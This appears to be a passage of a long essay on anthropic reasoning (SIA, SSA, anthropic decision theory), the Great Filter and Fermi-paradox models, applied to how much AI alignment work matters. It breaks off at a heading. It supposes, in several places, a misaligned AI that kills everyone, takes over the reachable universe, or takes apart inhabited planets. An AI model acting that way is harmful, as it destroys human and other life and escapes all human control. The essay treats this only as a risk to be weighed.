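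P(q) becomes P(q)/q, and P(v) becomes P(v)/v³

Let q be the chance that a civilization like ours goes on to fill space. If q is ten times smaller, ten times as many civilizations can arise before space is filled, so there can be ten times as many observers like us. Someone who starts with even odds between q = 1/2 and q = 1/200 should end up 99% confident of the lower value.

SIA's effect on estimates of expansion speed is even stronger, because the volume a civilization fills grows with the cube of its speed. Olson and Ord imagine someone who thinks the practical speed limit is equally likely to be 10% or 90% of the speed of light. Under SIA, that person should be 99.9% confident in the lower speed, at which roughly a thousand times as many civilizations could have arisen by now.

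A better survey of the sky could undo the shift in our estimate of the expansion speed, v. If expanding civilizations are slow, their light gets far ahead of them, so we should see many. A perfect survey that found none would return our estimate of v to its starting value. By Olson and Ord's formula, even a survey able to spot only a tenth of the visible civilizations would cut the 99.9% to about 88% if it found none. They leave open how many of these civilizations our existing observations should have revealed. In their model, no survey result changes the estimate of q.

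Olson and Ord show that SIA doesn't justify the comforting assumption that a low q means only that most civilizations prefer to stay at home. If q is the product of the chance of surviving and the chance of expanding after survival, and our estimates of the two are independent, SIA lowers both estimates. It also lowers our estimated chance of surviving each independent danger that all civilizations face on the way to expansion. Misaligned AI that expands would count as a success here, so the added risk comes only from disasters that leave nothing to spread.

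We could test one of the model's predictions fairly soon. If SIA is right, the practical speed limit for space travel should be surprisingly low, and projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, which aims for 20% of the speed of light, should run into frustrating difficulties. Olson and Ord say that if much faster travel starts to look practical, this would also discredit the model's prediction of greater extinction risk.

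### Does a late filter lower the stakes of alignment?

Imagine two worlds that are equally probable before any anthropic reasoning. In World E (for early filter), 10 civilizations reach our stage and half of them expand. In World L (for late filter), 10 million reach our stage but only 1 in 2 million expands. So five civilizations expand in each world, and they divide all the available space equally.

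SIA favours World L by a million to one, which cuts the chance that Earth's civilization expands from about 1 in 4 to about 1 in a million. If nothing expands from Earth, whether our AI was aligned makes no difference to distant galaxies, so the expected value of alignment work seems to fall by a factor of about 250,000.

But this calculation includes only one civilization's effect on the future. In World L, a million times as many civilizations face the same choice, and anthropic decision theory (ADT) includes their combined effect.

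*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) builds a decision theory from the ordinary probability of each world, the agent's values, and a "self-confirming linking", a belief about how different agents' decisions are related that comes true if they all hold it. For example, identical people who all expect to choose alike will do so, and each can then treat the decision as one made for all of them.

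In the earlier example, a machine creates 10 people if a coin lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails. Each of them can now buy a ticket for x pounds that pays £1 on tails. If they care about everyone's total winnings, buying gains 1,000 × (1 − x) pounds on tails and loses 10x pounds on heads, so they should pay up to 99p. SIA gives the same price for someone betting only for themselves. If they care about average winnings, they should pay up to 50p, which is the price SSA gives. Both calculations use a probability of 1/2 for tails, so the prices differ only because the people value different things.

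For someone who wants as much total good as possible, what matters about each world is the number of copies, times each one's chance of expanding, times the share of space each expanding civilization gets:

World E: 10 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1

World L: 10,000,000 × 1/2,000,000 × 1/5 = 1

Both come to 1, because in either world civilizations that were once in our position end up with all of the space. If alignment work makes their futures 1% better, all of that space becomes 1% better. SIA makes World L a million times as likely, but each civilization's expected effect there is a million times smaller. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a decision-theoretic approach of this kind alongside SIA and SSA, and credits Finnveden (2019) with applying it earlier.

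The balance doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Olson and Ord's model divides the prior probability of each q by q. But alignment can affect distant galaxies only if our civilization expands, which happens with probability q, so its expected impact includes a factor of q that cancels the anthropic shift. Olson and Ord find that the same cancellation would occur in our beliefs if humanity began to expand, though they point out that this good news would come too late to guide us.

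How much weight we should give each world therefore depends on both the rule we use to assign probabilities and whether we count the effects of our copies' choices. Here, SSA's reference class includes only people at our stage.

| Probabilities | Effects counted | Weight of World L compared with World E |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Our own civilization only | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| SSA | All copies | 1 to 1 |
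| SIA | Our own civilization only | 1 to 1 |
| SIA | All copies | 1,000,000 to 1 |

Armstrong notes that SSA with linked decisions generally leads to the same actions as SIA without them, which is why the two middle rows match. The bottom row includes the extra civilizations twice, once in the probabilities and again in the effects.

A late filter can still lower the stakes if it stops everyone. We can add a World N, in which 10 million civilizations reach our stage and none expands, and give each of the three worlds a prior probability of 1/3. Alignment has no effect on distant galaxies in World N, so its expected value under ADT falls by a third. An ordinary 1/3 chance that expansion is impossible would cause the same loss, which is far smaller than a reduction by a factor of 250,000.

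Aliens don't have to be exact copies of us for this to matter, but the theory is less settled when they aren't. Armstrong extends ADT to agents who differ, though they would also have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating. A large enough universe would also contain exact copies of our civilization, and more of them if civilizations are common.

### When the balance fails

The balance holds because the benefit depends on expansion, so it fails for someone who cares only about people alive today. A policy that helps the present generation helps 10 generations in World E and 10 million in World L, so such an altruist who counts all copies should act almost as if World L were certain. Hardly any AI expands there, whether aligned or misaligned, so other threats to civilizations at our stage deserve more attention. The obstacle in World L might be an AI that kills everyone and stops,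 or it might not be deadly at all, if travel between stars is too hard.

For people who value both present and future generations, World L makes the present count for more, but usually not enough to change the answer. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars. If the future around each star were worth as much as one present generation, the long-term future would still outweigh all 10 million present generations in World L by a factor of 10¹⁴.

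The balance can also fail for work that raises the chance of survival instead of improving what happens afterward. In the original example, five civilizations already fill the available space, so extra survivors would add nothing if all civilizations used space equally well. Suppose instead that there is empty space for every additional civilization that expands. A project that raises each civilization's chance by 2% of its current value increases the expected number of expanding civilizations from 5 to 5.1 in both worlds. But a project that adds one percentage point to each chance increases that number by 0.1 in World E and by 100,000 in World L, so World L deserves a million times as much weight.

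*Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* uses similar reasoning to justify working against late filters. Such work wastes resources in universes where the filter is early, but it helps in universes where the filter is late, and those contain more copies of us. The post argues that a late filter shouldn't count as bad news, since a universe with a late filter has more life than one with an early filter. Hanson replied that this may be true from a God's-eye view, but people who know they have already passed the early steps have good reason to be discouraged.

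Such a project seems unlikely to work in World L, though. *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012) points out that if almost every civilization fails, almost none adopts a strategy that works. Our having adopted a strategy is then strong evidence that it will fail, unless we have reason to think that very few others have tried anything as good. Knowing about the Great Filter doesn't make us unusual enough, because many civilizations would figure out that it exists.

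This limit is tight in World L, where only five civilizations expand after everything that all 10 million have tried. At most 500 of them can have carried out a project that added a percentage point to each one's chances, and the number is that high only if the project accounted for all five successes. The project therefore produces at most 5 extra expanding civilizations in World L, compared with 0.1 in World E if all ten carry it out. This reduces World L's advantage from a factor of a million to at most 50.

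Most alignment work is less affected by this problem because it tries to change which kind of AI expands. The exception is work to prevent an AI that kills everyone and then doesn't expand, which raises the chance of expansion just as preventing a deadly pandemic would.

### The simulation reply

Mark Xu and Carl Shulman argue in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* that SIA doesn't support a late filter. Grace's argument assumes that people who seem to be at our stage exist only on young planets like Earth. But a civilization that had settled many galaxies could run computer simulations of earlier history, and the people in them would also seem to be at our stage.

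Xu and Shulman suppose that expanding civilizations produce a trillion times as many simulated observers like us per galaxy as there would be ordinary observers in a galaxy full of civilizations that fail. SIA then favours expansion with simulations over Grace's late filter by a trillion to one, other things being equal. Even if there were only a 1% chance that such simulations are feasible and conscious, the odds would still be ten billion to one.

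Simulations could remove almost all of SIA's support for a late filter. Suppose the five expanding civilizations in each of Worlds E and L simulate a total of 10¹⁵ civilizations at our stage. World E then has 10¹⁵ + 10 civilizations that seem to be in our position, and World L has 10¹⁵ + 10⁷. SIA now favors World L by only about one part in a hundred million, down from a million to one, while World N, where nobody expands to run simulations, becomes extremely improbable. Xu and Shulman conclude that SIA implies we are probably in a simulation and provides little evidence about late filters outside it.

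This is a strong reply to anyone who uses SIA to argue for a late filter, because it applies the same rule consistently. It still depends on expanding civilizations choosing to simulate people like us in large numbers.

The reply doesn't remove the reason to work on alignment. Simulated people may have no galaxies to settle, but the unsimulated civilizations still control as much space, and their choices have the same weight under ADT as before. The simulated copies increase the weight of benefits to people alive now, because they can help those around them even if their world never expands.

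### Is SIA too presumptuous to act on?

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is the story of the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates that look equally good. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. As the physicists prepare an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely.

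The late-filter argument relies on the same kind of step, as do other claims about life. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) consider the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. They note that some people may object to SIA because it supports the view that intelligence evolves easily almost before anyone looks at the evidence from evolution.

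Philosophers disagree about how damaging this is. In *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) argues that SIA is still better than SSA, and that we should consider accepting SIA's verdict on the Presumptuous Philosopher. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) prefer a rule they call full indexical conditioning. It multiplies the chance that someone with your exact memories exists by the chance of picking that person at random from everyone in the reference class.

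A larger population increases the first chance and decreases the second, so the two effects can cancel. In their example, Alice knows only that she was born in Wales. This is evidence that the Welsh make up a large share of the people in the reference class, but it isn't direct evidence of how many people there are. Full indexical conditioning would therefore remove SIA's general weighting toward crowded universes. It wouldn't rule out every argument for a late filter, because the share of people at our stage can still depend on how many civilizations go on to have vast numbers of descendants.

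ADT lets us act without settling the dispute. Armstrong considers a case with one such philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger. A philosopher who cares only about their own winnings should accept only even odds on being in the larger universe. A philosopher who cares about everyone's total winnings should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because a correct bet in the larger universe pays off a trillion trillion times. The extreme odds reflect the number of people who win the bet, so the philosopher doesn't need to be sure of the physics. Xu and Shulman also prefer an approach like ADT to SIA, partly because they think it avoids some self-destructive confusions.

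So rejecting SIA as a guide to belief doesn't by itself change what alignment is worth, because someone who counts the effects of all copies still gives Worlds E and L equal weight. But someone who uses SSA with a reference class of only people at our stage, and counts only our own civilization's effects, should give World E a million times the weight of World L and plan mainly for a universe where civilizations like ours are rare.

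## If we are alone in the reachable universe

If civilizations are rare enough, we have no rivals for any of the space we could reach. The volume V that AI from Earth ends up controlling would then be limited only by physics, how soon the AI sets out, and how fast it travels.

### Why solitude would raise the stakes

If we are alone, every reachable galaxy is open to whatever expands from Earth. Suppose the value that can be created is proportional to the number of galaxies reached. A misaligned AI would then waste nearly all the value the reachable universe could have held, and no one else would make up the loss. If aligned AI is worth 1 per unit of volume and misaligned AI 0.1, misalignment loses 90% of that value. If rivals were going to take 95% of the space anyway, the loss would be 90% of the remaining 5%, so the stakes are twenty times as large if we are alone.

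Several writers connected with Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute have made parts of this argument. Oxford Martin School's *Why do philosophers care whether alien life is out there?* argues that "if we are alone in the universe, we have a huge moral responsibility", since we can fill it with life and consciousness or fail to. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hopes that probes find Mars completely sterile, because life that had started there independently would make an early filter less likely, and Bostrom thinks an early filter is our best hope of a long future. An early filter would also mean that we are probably the only civilization in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe. Life beyond the observable universe can never visit us or hear from us, so it doesn't reduce the resources we could use.

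Common Dreams (2021) reports a more modest claim by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that we may be the only intelligent beings in our galaxy and perhaps in the Virgo supercluster. The supercluster is roughly 100 million light years across, and the reachable universe is 33 billion. The supercluster is thus less than a millionth of the volume that must contain no other intelligent beings for the full argument to hold.

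Being alone might also matter for reasons unrelated to volume. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, Kahane (2013) distinguishes a thing's value from its significance, which is how much attention it deserves once we consider everything else. Pain is equally bad however much life the universe contains. But if we are alone, life on Earth may be the only thing anywhere that deserves attention, and if we create a hell here, we make the universe itself bad. Kahane adds that rarity can increase value, as with the last surviving statue of its kind. Rarity is a reason to preserve intelligent life, but a weaker reason to spread it over billions of galaxies, where it would no longer be rare.

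Being alone also gives us time. Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that whether the steady loss of galaxies calls for haste depends on the proportion we lose. At one part in five billion per year, a century's delay would lose us one part in 50 million. With the values above, a century spent on alignment would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of aligned AI by as little as one in 45 million, provided that no other disaster struck in the meantime.

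### How likely are we to be alone?

People used to estimate how many detectable civilizations exist by putting a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions that go on to have planets, life, intelligence and detectable technology, and by how long civilizations stay detectable. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord object in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that single guesses hide how little we know about these factors.

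"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example with nine factors that are multiplied together, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each factor gives every star a one in a billion chance of producing a civilization. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance of an empty galaxy would be around 4 in 10⁴⁴. But drawing each factor at random from its range gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilizations, because a few draws produce a great many and offset those that produce almost none.

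Sandberg and colleagues apply the method to the real equation in two ways. Recombining other researchers' published guesses gives a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and 10% that we are alone in the observable universe. Using their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty, they get 52% and 38%. They then ask how much our failure to find anyone should raise those figures, which depends on what we think we would have noticed:

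| What we have failed to find | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Before counting any search | 52% | 38% |
| A civilization around any of 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| A civilization within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| A civilization using most of its galaxy's starlight, among 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Settlers who have spread to our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

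Radio searches have covered too little to change the estimates much. The absence of settlers changes them a great deal if we accept that a civilization could cross the galaxy in much less time than the galaxy has existed. In every row, finding no aliens mainly lowers the estimated chance of life starting on a planet and hardly changes the estimated lifetime of civilizations. Sandberg and colleagues therefore think that the filter is probably early and that not finding aliens is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

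These results depend heavily on the assumed range for how often life starts. Sandberg and colleagues assume a median rate of once per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. That leaves about one chance in six that the rate is below once per 10⁵⁰ habitable planets. If life instead starts on at least one habitable planet in a hundred, and the paper's other ranges stay the same, then even with every factor at its lowest we should expect about a thousand civilizations in the observable universe, and we would almost certainly not be alone.

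The method is also lopsided, because a fraction can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small. Wider uncertainty therefore mostly raises the chance that we are alone. This is true even when we are uncertain because life might have started by some additional route, which should make life more common.

The case for the optimistic range is that life appeared fairly early on Earth. Sandberg and colleagues reply that observers can only arise where life started early enough to leave time for them, which weakens that evidence. Bostrom points out that several hundred million years passed between the Earth's formation and the first known life, long enough for an extremely unlikely event to happen. Nobody has seen life begin from non-living matter. Confidence that the chance is at least 1% is even harder to justify than a spread of 50 orders of magnitude.

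*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) starts from the same ranges and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In Baak and Snoek's own run of the model, the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe is below one in 26% of outcomes. They then discard every outcome where that number is below 0.051, because such a universe would have less than a 5% chance of producing even one civilization, and ours has produced at least one. This removes about a quarter of the outcomes, and 97.6% of the rest have an expected number above one.

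The chance that someone else exists is probably close to 97.6% in their model, though not equal to it. The chance is only 42% if the expected number is exactly one, but most of the remaining outcomes have expected numbers far above one.

The argument is weakest where it treats our existence as evidence. Baak and Snoek follow Daniel Whitmire, who compares this to judging whether a coin is fair after a long run of heads. He argues that we should ask how likely the run was before the tosses, even though we know the result. But someone would have been there to see tails, whereas no one can see a universe without observers. In a large enough universe, every civilization will find at least one civilization (itself) in the region it can observe, however rare civilizations are. Someone who uses SSA and counts only people at our stage should therefore discard nothing. SIA would favour crowded outcomes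 even more strongly than Baak and Snoek do.

Baak and Snoek leave out the Fermi observation, but on their approach, including it would not make it likely again that we are alone. In the bottom row of the table, 15% of the probability is on an expected number above one in the observable universe. By a rough calculation, cutting off everything below 0.051 would raise that to nearly 90%. We would then be alone in the Milky Way, with others somewhere beyond it. So with the same model and the same empty sky, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is either 85% or little more than 10%, depending on what we infer from our own existence. Bostrom favors solitude, calling other civilizations in the observable universe "arguably not even likely".

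### From the observable universe to the reachable one

Both estimates are for the observable universe, which has about 22 times the volume of the reachable one, so there could be other civilizations that we will never be able to reach. In Sandberg and colleagues' model, going from one galaxy to the whole observable universe, a factor of about ten billion, lowers the chance that we are alone by only 14 percentage points. Going from the observable universe to the reachable one, a factor of 22, should therefore raise it by only one or two points.

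The difference is much larger if there is about one civilization per observable universe, which is Baak and Snoek's baseline. The chance of another civilization is then 42% in the observable universe but about 3% in the reachable universe. Rivals could still compete with us from up to twice the reachable radius, and the chance of at least one within that distance is about 18%.

The Drake equation miscounts our potential competitors in two other ways. It leaves out civilizations that will appear over the next few billion years, any of which might want the same galaxies, because it counts only those detectable at one time. It also includes civilizations that never leave home, which would not compete with us. For the stakes of alignment, we are alone if nobody else *expands* into the space we could use, which is more likely than having no neighbours at all.

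### If value doesn't keep pace with resources

The stakes rise twentyfold only if twenty times the space is worth twenty times as much. If value instead grows with the square root of the space a civilization controls, 5% of the reachable universe is worth 22% of the whole, and being alone raises the stakes by a factor of about four and a half. If value grows with the logarithm of the number of stars, the 5% share is worth 94% of the whole, since it still contains about 5 × 10¹⁹ of the 10²¹ stars, and being alone makes almost no difference to the stakes.

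That reasoning applies the diminishing returns to each civilization separately. They might apply to the total amount of good in the reachable universe instead, for instance because what matters is that great art or great happiness exists somewhere. In that case, solitude makes our share more important. Take the square root again, and suppose that others use 95% of the space as well as we would while a misaligned AI makes nothing of our 5%. The total falls only from 1 to √0.95, a loss of 2.5%. If we are alone, the same failure loses everything, so solitude raises the stakes by a factor of 40. (Extending the total to an infinite universe would undo this, because other civilizations would already have supplied any amount of good, whether or not we had neighbours.)

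Diminishing returns may also apply only to good things. A second galaxy of happy lives might add less value than the first, while a second galaxy of suffering seems just as bad. Anyone who holds both views should still expect the stakes to grow with V if a misaligned AI might create suffering on a large scale. Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason to doubt the factor of twenty, but they don't show that being alone is unimportant.

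### Another species on Earth

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* points out that the universe may not stay empty after human extinction. Even if no aliens come, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth and use the endowment. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, and a species that set out 100 million years from now could still reach about 98% of the galaxies reachable today.

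How likely this is depends on which steps were hard. If life is rare because it almost never starts, as Sandberg and colleagues suspect, a successor on Earth wouldn't have to repeat the unlikely step. If the hard step was the evolution of human-level intelligence, we may be alone for a reason that also makes a successor improbable. Bostrom regards the evolution of modern humans from *Homo erectus* as a weak candidate for a hard step because it happened quickly. Complex cells are a stronger candidate because they took about 1.8 billion years to evolve from simple cells and apparently evolved only once.

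The chance of intelligence evolving again also depends on how much life survives. A pandemic that killed only humans would leave apes, crows and octopuses, which would have hundreds of millions of years to evolve. If a catastrophe left only bacteria, evolving intelligence again would probably take all of Earth's remaining habitable time.

An expanding misaligned AI would prevent any such second attempt, because it would control both the Earth and the galaxies a successor species might have settled. An AI that killed everyone and then shut down might allow one, if enough of the biosphere survived. The possibility of a later species therefore makes extinction less bad, but it doesn't reduce the stakes of alignment, which are the difference in value between an expanding aligned AI and an expanding misaligned one.

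### No aliens to harm

A misaligned AI is less dangerous in one respect if we are alone, because it cannot conquer other civilizations or wipe out young ones before they can defend themselves. The stakes are then limited to what happens to life from Earth, what the AI creates, and what an aligned AI would have created instead.

Suppose that rivals leave AI from Earth with only 5% of the reachable universe. If no aliens live in that space, the stakes are 0.045. If aliens do live there, and a misaligned AI would cause them 0.5 of harm per unit of volume while an aligned AI would cause none, the stakes rise to 0.07. That is still far below 0.9, the stakes if we are alone. For the stakes to exceed 0.9, the harm would have to be more than about 17 per unit of volume, or 17 times the value that an aligned AI creates there.

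Other planets could also have life even if we are the only civilization. If the hard step came after animals evolved, many worlds could have animals but no civilization. Kahane notes that most people think sentient life has value even without human intelligence. A misaligned AI that took those planets apart for materials would kill the animals living on them.

### The bet on solitude

Nobody knows whether we are alone, but we may not need to know in order to decide what to work on. Call the stakes 1 if we are alone, and suppose that competition would leave us 5% of the reachable universe, roughly what one simulation of rival civilizations implies. With even odds, the expected stakes are

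(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.05) = 0.525

and 0.5 of that, or 95%, comes from the case where we are alone. The result is less lopsided if a civilization's resources have diminishing returns:

| How value grows with the space controlled | Stakes with a 5% share | Expected stakes | Part from the solitary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.05 | 0.525 | 95% |
| With its square root | 0.22 | 0.61 | 82% |
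| With the logarithm of the number of stars | 0.94 | 0.97 | 52% |

If value is proportional to space, the possibility that we are alone in the reachable universe contributes more than half of the expected stakes as long as its probability is above about 4.8%. It contributes 99% if its probability is 85%, and a third if its probability is 2.4%, which is the share of outcomes in Baak and Snoek's model with an expected number below one.

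This is a reason to plan as though we were alone, even for someone who thinks we probably aren't. It doesn't make being alone more likely, and it affects only choices that would differ between the two cases. Most alignment work helps by the same proportion in both, so planning as though we were alone changes how valuable that work is but not which work to do. A project to prepare AI for meeting aliens is different, because it helps only if they exist. If the two cases are equally likely, such a project would have to improve our share of a crowded universe by 20% to match one that improves an empty universe by 1%.

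The bet counts only what our own civilization controls. If we count the choices of all copies, as in ADT, twenty civilizations that each control 5% matter as much as one that controls everything, so the solitary case loses its advantage. If we also weight the probability of the crowded case by its number of copies, the bet could reverse.

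## If other civilizations are expanding: how much of the universe is left for us

If other civilizations are spreading through space, the volume V that AI from Earth could control depends on how many there are, when they set out and how fast they travel. Nobody can measure these things while no such civilization is visible, but two models estimate them from how often habitable planets form, the fact that nobody has arrived here, and the fact that we exist. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, concludes that a civilization from Earth would get about 5% of the reachable universe on average. The Center on Long-Term Risk simulated a universe with about 7,000 expanding civilizations in each volume the size of the observable universe, and got shares from 0.1% to 100%, depending mainly on how one reasons from our own existence.

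### Who gets which galaxies

Both models assume that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, argues that self-reproducing spacecraft could fill a galaxy in less time than it takes to cross the gap to the next one, so new arrivals would nearly always find a galaxy either empty or full. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, argues that nobody would invade a full one, because a defender who can turn matter into energy could threaten to burn up the galaxy's resources. The invader would then be worse off than if it had stayed away. The threat wouldn't deter an invader that wanted something other than resources.

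Olson notes that even a species with no interest in space could start a rival expansion by accident, because a carelessly designed superintelligence would probably gather resources whatever its goal was.

A civilization that sets out earlier can reach much more of the universe, because the expansion of space keeps putting galaxies out of reach. Finnveden calculates that a civilization that set out five billion years ago could reach 2.7 times the volume we can, while one that sets out ten billion years from now could reach 15% of what we can. The Sun seems to have formed later than most stars, so we should expect some rivals to have had a long head start.

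### From an empty sky to a 5% share

The main unknown in Finnveden's model is the fraction f of Earth-like planets that eventually produce an expanding civilization. It is the product of the probabilities that life starts, that life leads to intelligence, and that intelligent beings send probes to other galaxies. For the origin of life, Finnveden keeps Sandberg and colleagues' spread of 50 orders of magnitude but chooses a much lower median, so the model's starting estimate is that life is extremely rare.

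The empty sky rules out large values of f. Let n be the number of planets where a civilization could have arisen early enough, and near enough, to have reached the Milky Way by now. The chance that none of them did so is

(1 − f)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nf)

Finnveden then gives each value of f more weight the more copies of our civilization it implies. There are more copies if life and intelligence arise easily. Whether civilizations later launch probes makes no difference to how many reach our stage. So for any given chance of launching, the number of copies is proportional to f, and the two adjustments together multiply the prior by

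f × e^(−nf)

The product nf is the number of expanding civilizations that we should have expected to reach our galaxy by now. If nf is 0.01, the multiplier (in units of 1/n) is about 0.01. It rises to 0.37 if nf is 1 and falls to 0.0005 if nf is 10. Most of the weight therefore goes to universes where expanding civilizations are about as common as they can be without making the empty sky surprising. Almost any prior gives this result, provided it assigns a non-negligible probability to life being fairly common. SIA treats these weights as probabilities, while ADT, which Finnveden prefers, uses them as decision weights.

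Finnveden used a simulation to convert each value of f into shares of space. It uses 100,000 random points to represent about 400 billion galaxies, which are all those from which a probe could someday meet one of ours. In roughly the first 60 billion years after the Big Bang, any unclaimed point can produce a civilization, which then spreads at 80% of light speed. Its probes stop every 300 million years to reaccelerate to full speed. Finnveden ran the simulation 500 times for each value of f, then compared when rivals reach each point with when probes leaving Earth now would get there.

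At the median value of f, Earth's probes arrive first at 0.5% of the space they can reach, and rivals would later have taken nearly all of that if Earth had not. The average share over all values of f is higher, about 5%, because Earth gets far more in the less crowded universes.

If a civilization from Earth never expanded, others would eventually fill a share of the space it would have claimed. This share is the replacement fraction, and Finnveden's average for it is 64%. The other 36% would stay empty forever. Since a civilization from Earth would claim 5% of the reachable universe, its failure to expand would leave only about 1.8% of the reachable universe (36% of 5%) unused.

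Rivals take 95% of the reachable universe but would fill only 64% of our share, because most of our expected share comes from sparse universes. Suppose there are two possible universes with equal weight. In the crowded one, Earth gets 0.5%, and rivals would have filled all of that share. In the sparse one, Earth gets 9.5%, and rivals would have filled 62% of that share. Earth's average share is then 5%, and the replacement fraction is (0.5 + 5.9) / 10, or 64%.

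### How far the estimate moves

Finnveden varied the assumptions and got replacement fractions between roughly 50% and 80%:

| Assumption | Replacement fraction |
|---|---|
| Planets form early and civilizations develop quickly | 49% |
| Probes launch at 80% of light speed and never speed up again | 51% |
| Civilizations travel at half of light speed and are visible from afar | 56% |
| Civilizations take 2 to 4.55 billion years to develop | 60% |
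| Base case | 64% |
| Civilizations take 4.55 to 8 billion years to develop | 73% |
| Planets form late and civilizations develop slowly | 81% |

If planets form late, more civilizations appear at about the same time as ours and each gets more space. Weighting the cases by copies and by the space they control therefore favours the late case over the base case by 7.5 to 1, and the base case over the early one by about 6 to 1. This is a reason to lean towards the higher figures, unless astronomers have strong evidence against late planet formation.

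The speed of travel doesn't affect how much of the universe is left for us, as long as probes can keep getting back up to full speed. If probes travel ten times as fast, a thousand times as many planets could have sent some here by now, so their absence implies that expanding civilizations are a thousand times rarer. But each civilization can also fill a thousand times the volume in future, so the two effects cancel.

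The model's greatest weakness is that it assumes a gradual change in how often civilizations appear. Some astronomers have suggested that gamma-ray bursts, which were more frequent in the past, kept sterilizing planets until recently. Civilizations like ours would then be among the first everywhere and would get most of the space. Finnveden thinks a sudden change is unlikely because the number of bursts varies so much between galaxies, but guesses that weighting by copies would favour the idea by a factor of ten or a hundred. Finnveden also can't rule out that travel between galaxies is impossible, and says only that the replacement fraction is probably between 30% and 95%.

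ADT can support planning for a crowded universe more strongly than SIA does. Armstrong gives an example in a comment on Finnveden's post, comparing a theory on which only Earth has life but was certain to have it with one on which every planet has a 50% chance. SIA favours the first theory by two to one, because it makes our own existence twice as likely. Someone who uses ADT and wants as much total good as possible gives far more weight to the second, because they also care about beings elsewhere who reason as we do, even if those beings evolved differently.

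### The argument from our early date

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness*, Hanson, Martin, McCarter and colleagues (2021) treat humanity's early arrival as evidence that the universe is crowded. They model "grabby" civilizations, which all expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they control, and vanish only if another displaces them. New grabby civilizations cannot arise in space that another already holds. The model's three parameters are how often such civilizations appear, how fast they expand, and how steeply their rate of appearance rises over time.

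The rate rises because intelligent life probably had to get through several hard steps. If there are six, and each would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of finishing them all by time t grows roughly as t⁶. A planet habitable for 50 billion years is then a million times as likely to produce a civilization as one habitable for five billion, like Earth. Some red dwarfs should burn for trillions of years, and they have about 50 times as many rocky planets as stars more like the Sun do. If those planets can support advanced life, nearly all civilizations should appear long after today.

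According to Hanson and colleagues, we appeared early in the universe's history because a civilization can arise on its own only before grabby civilizations fill all the space, which they will soon do. In *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson expects grabby civilizations to control the whole universe within a billion years.

The Center on Long-Term Risk builds on this model but objects to the reasoning. It argues that a simpler explanation for when we appeared is that planets around red dwarfs can't support advanced life, in which case we aren't early. It also argues that Hanson and colleagues switch reference classes. They infer that there were many hard steps by comparing us with life on planets that last about as long as Earth, but infer that we are early by comparing us with all advanced life. Compared only with the narrower class, we aren't especially early, because star formation is winding down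 and such planets will soon become rare. If we use the wider class throughout, and long-lived planets are habitable, the time we appeared suggests that there were few hard steps.

This objection is serious because the deadline has much less to explain if either half of the puzzle is removed. It doesn't affect Finnveden's argument, which uses the number of civilizations like ours and doesn't depend on our being early.

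### Two crowded universes

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes in detail two universes that show how much the choice of rule matters. One is the simulated universe that best fits the evidence under SIA, with about 7,000 expanding civilizations per volume the size of the observable universe. There, only 2.5% of civilizations at our stage go on to expand. If Earth's did, it would get about 0.1% of the reachable universe, which is still some 20 million galaxies.

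The other is a universe that would count heavily for someone who uses ADT and wants as much total good as possible. It has only about 150 expanding civilizations per observable-sized volume, and about 90% of civilizations at our stage start expanding. They travel at 85% of light speed. Earth's civilization would get 31% of the reachable universe, about half of what it could have reached without rivals. The median wait before we could see another expanding civilization is 20 billion years.

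Both universes have many civilizations, but our future would be very different in each. The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights a universe by how many civilizations are in our position. Under anthropic decision theory (ADT), for someone who values total good, a universe's decision weight also depends on how likely each of those civilizations is to expand and how much volume it would get.

This can reverse the ranking, as it does with the published figures. The first universe has 7,000 / 0.025 = 280,000 civilizations that reach our stage per observable-sized volume, and the second has 150 / 0.9, or about 167. If the same small share of them are in exactly our position, SIA favours the first universe by about 1,700 to one, before priors. But the expected share of the reachable universe for each copy of us is 0.025 × 0.001 = 0.000025 in the first universe and 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.28 in the second,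 about 11,000 times as much. The second universe therefore gets between six and seven times as much decision weight as the first.

The second universe is only one example, and the full set of universes is more crowded on average. Weighting each universe by its decision weight, the Center on Long-Term Risk finds an average of around 40 expanding civilizations in a volume the size of the reachable universe, or nearly 900 in one the size of the observable universe.

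### The rule decides whether we have rivals at all

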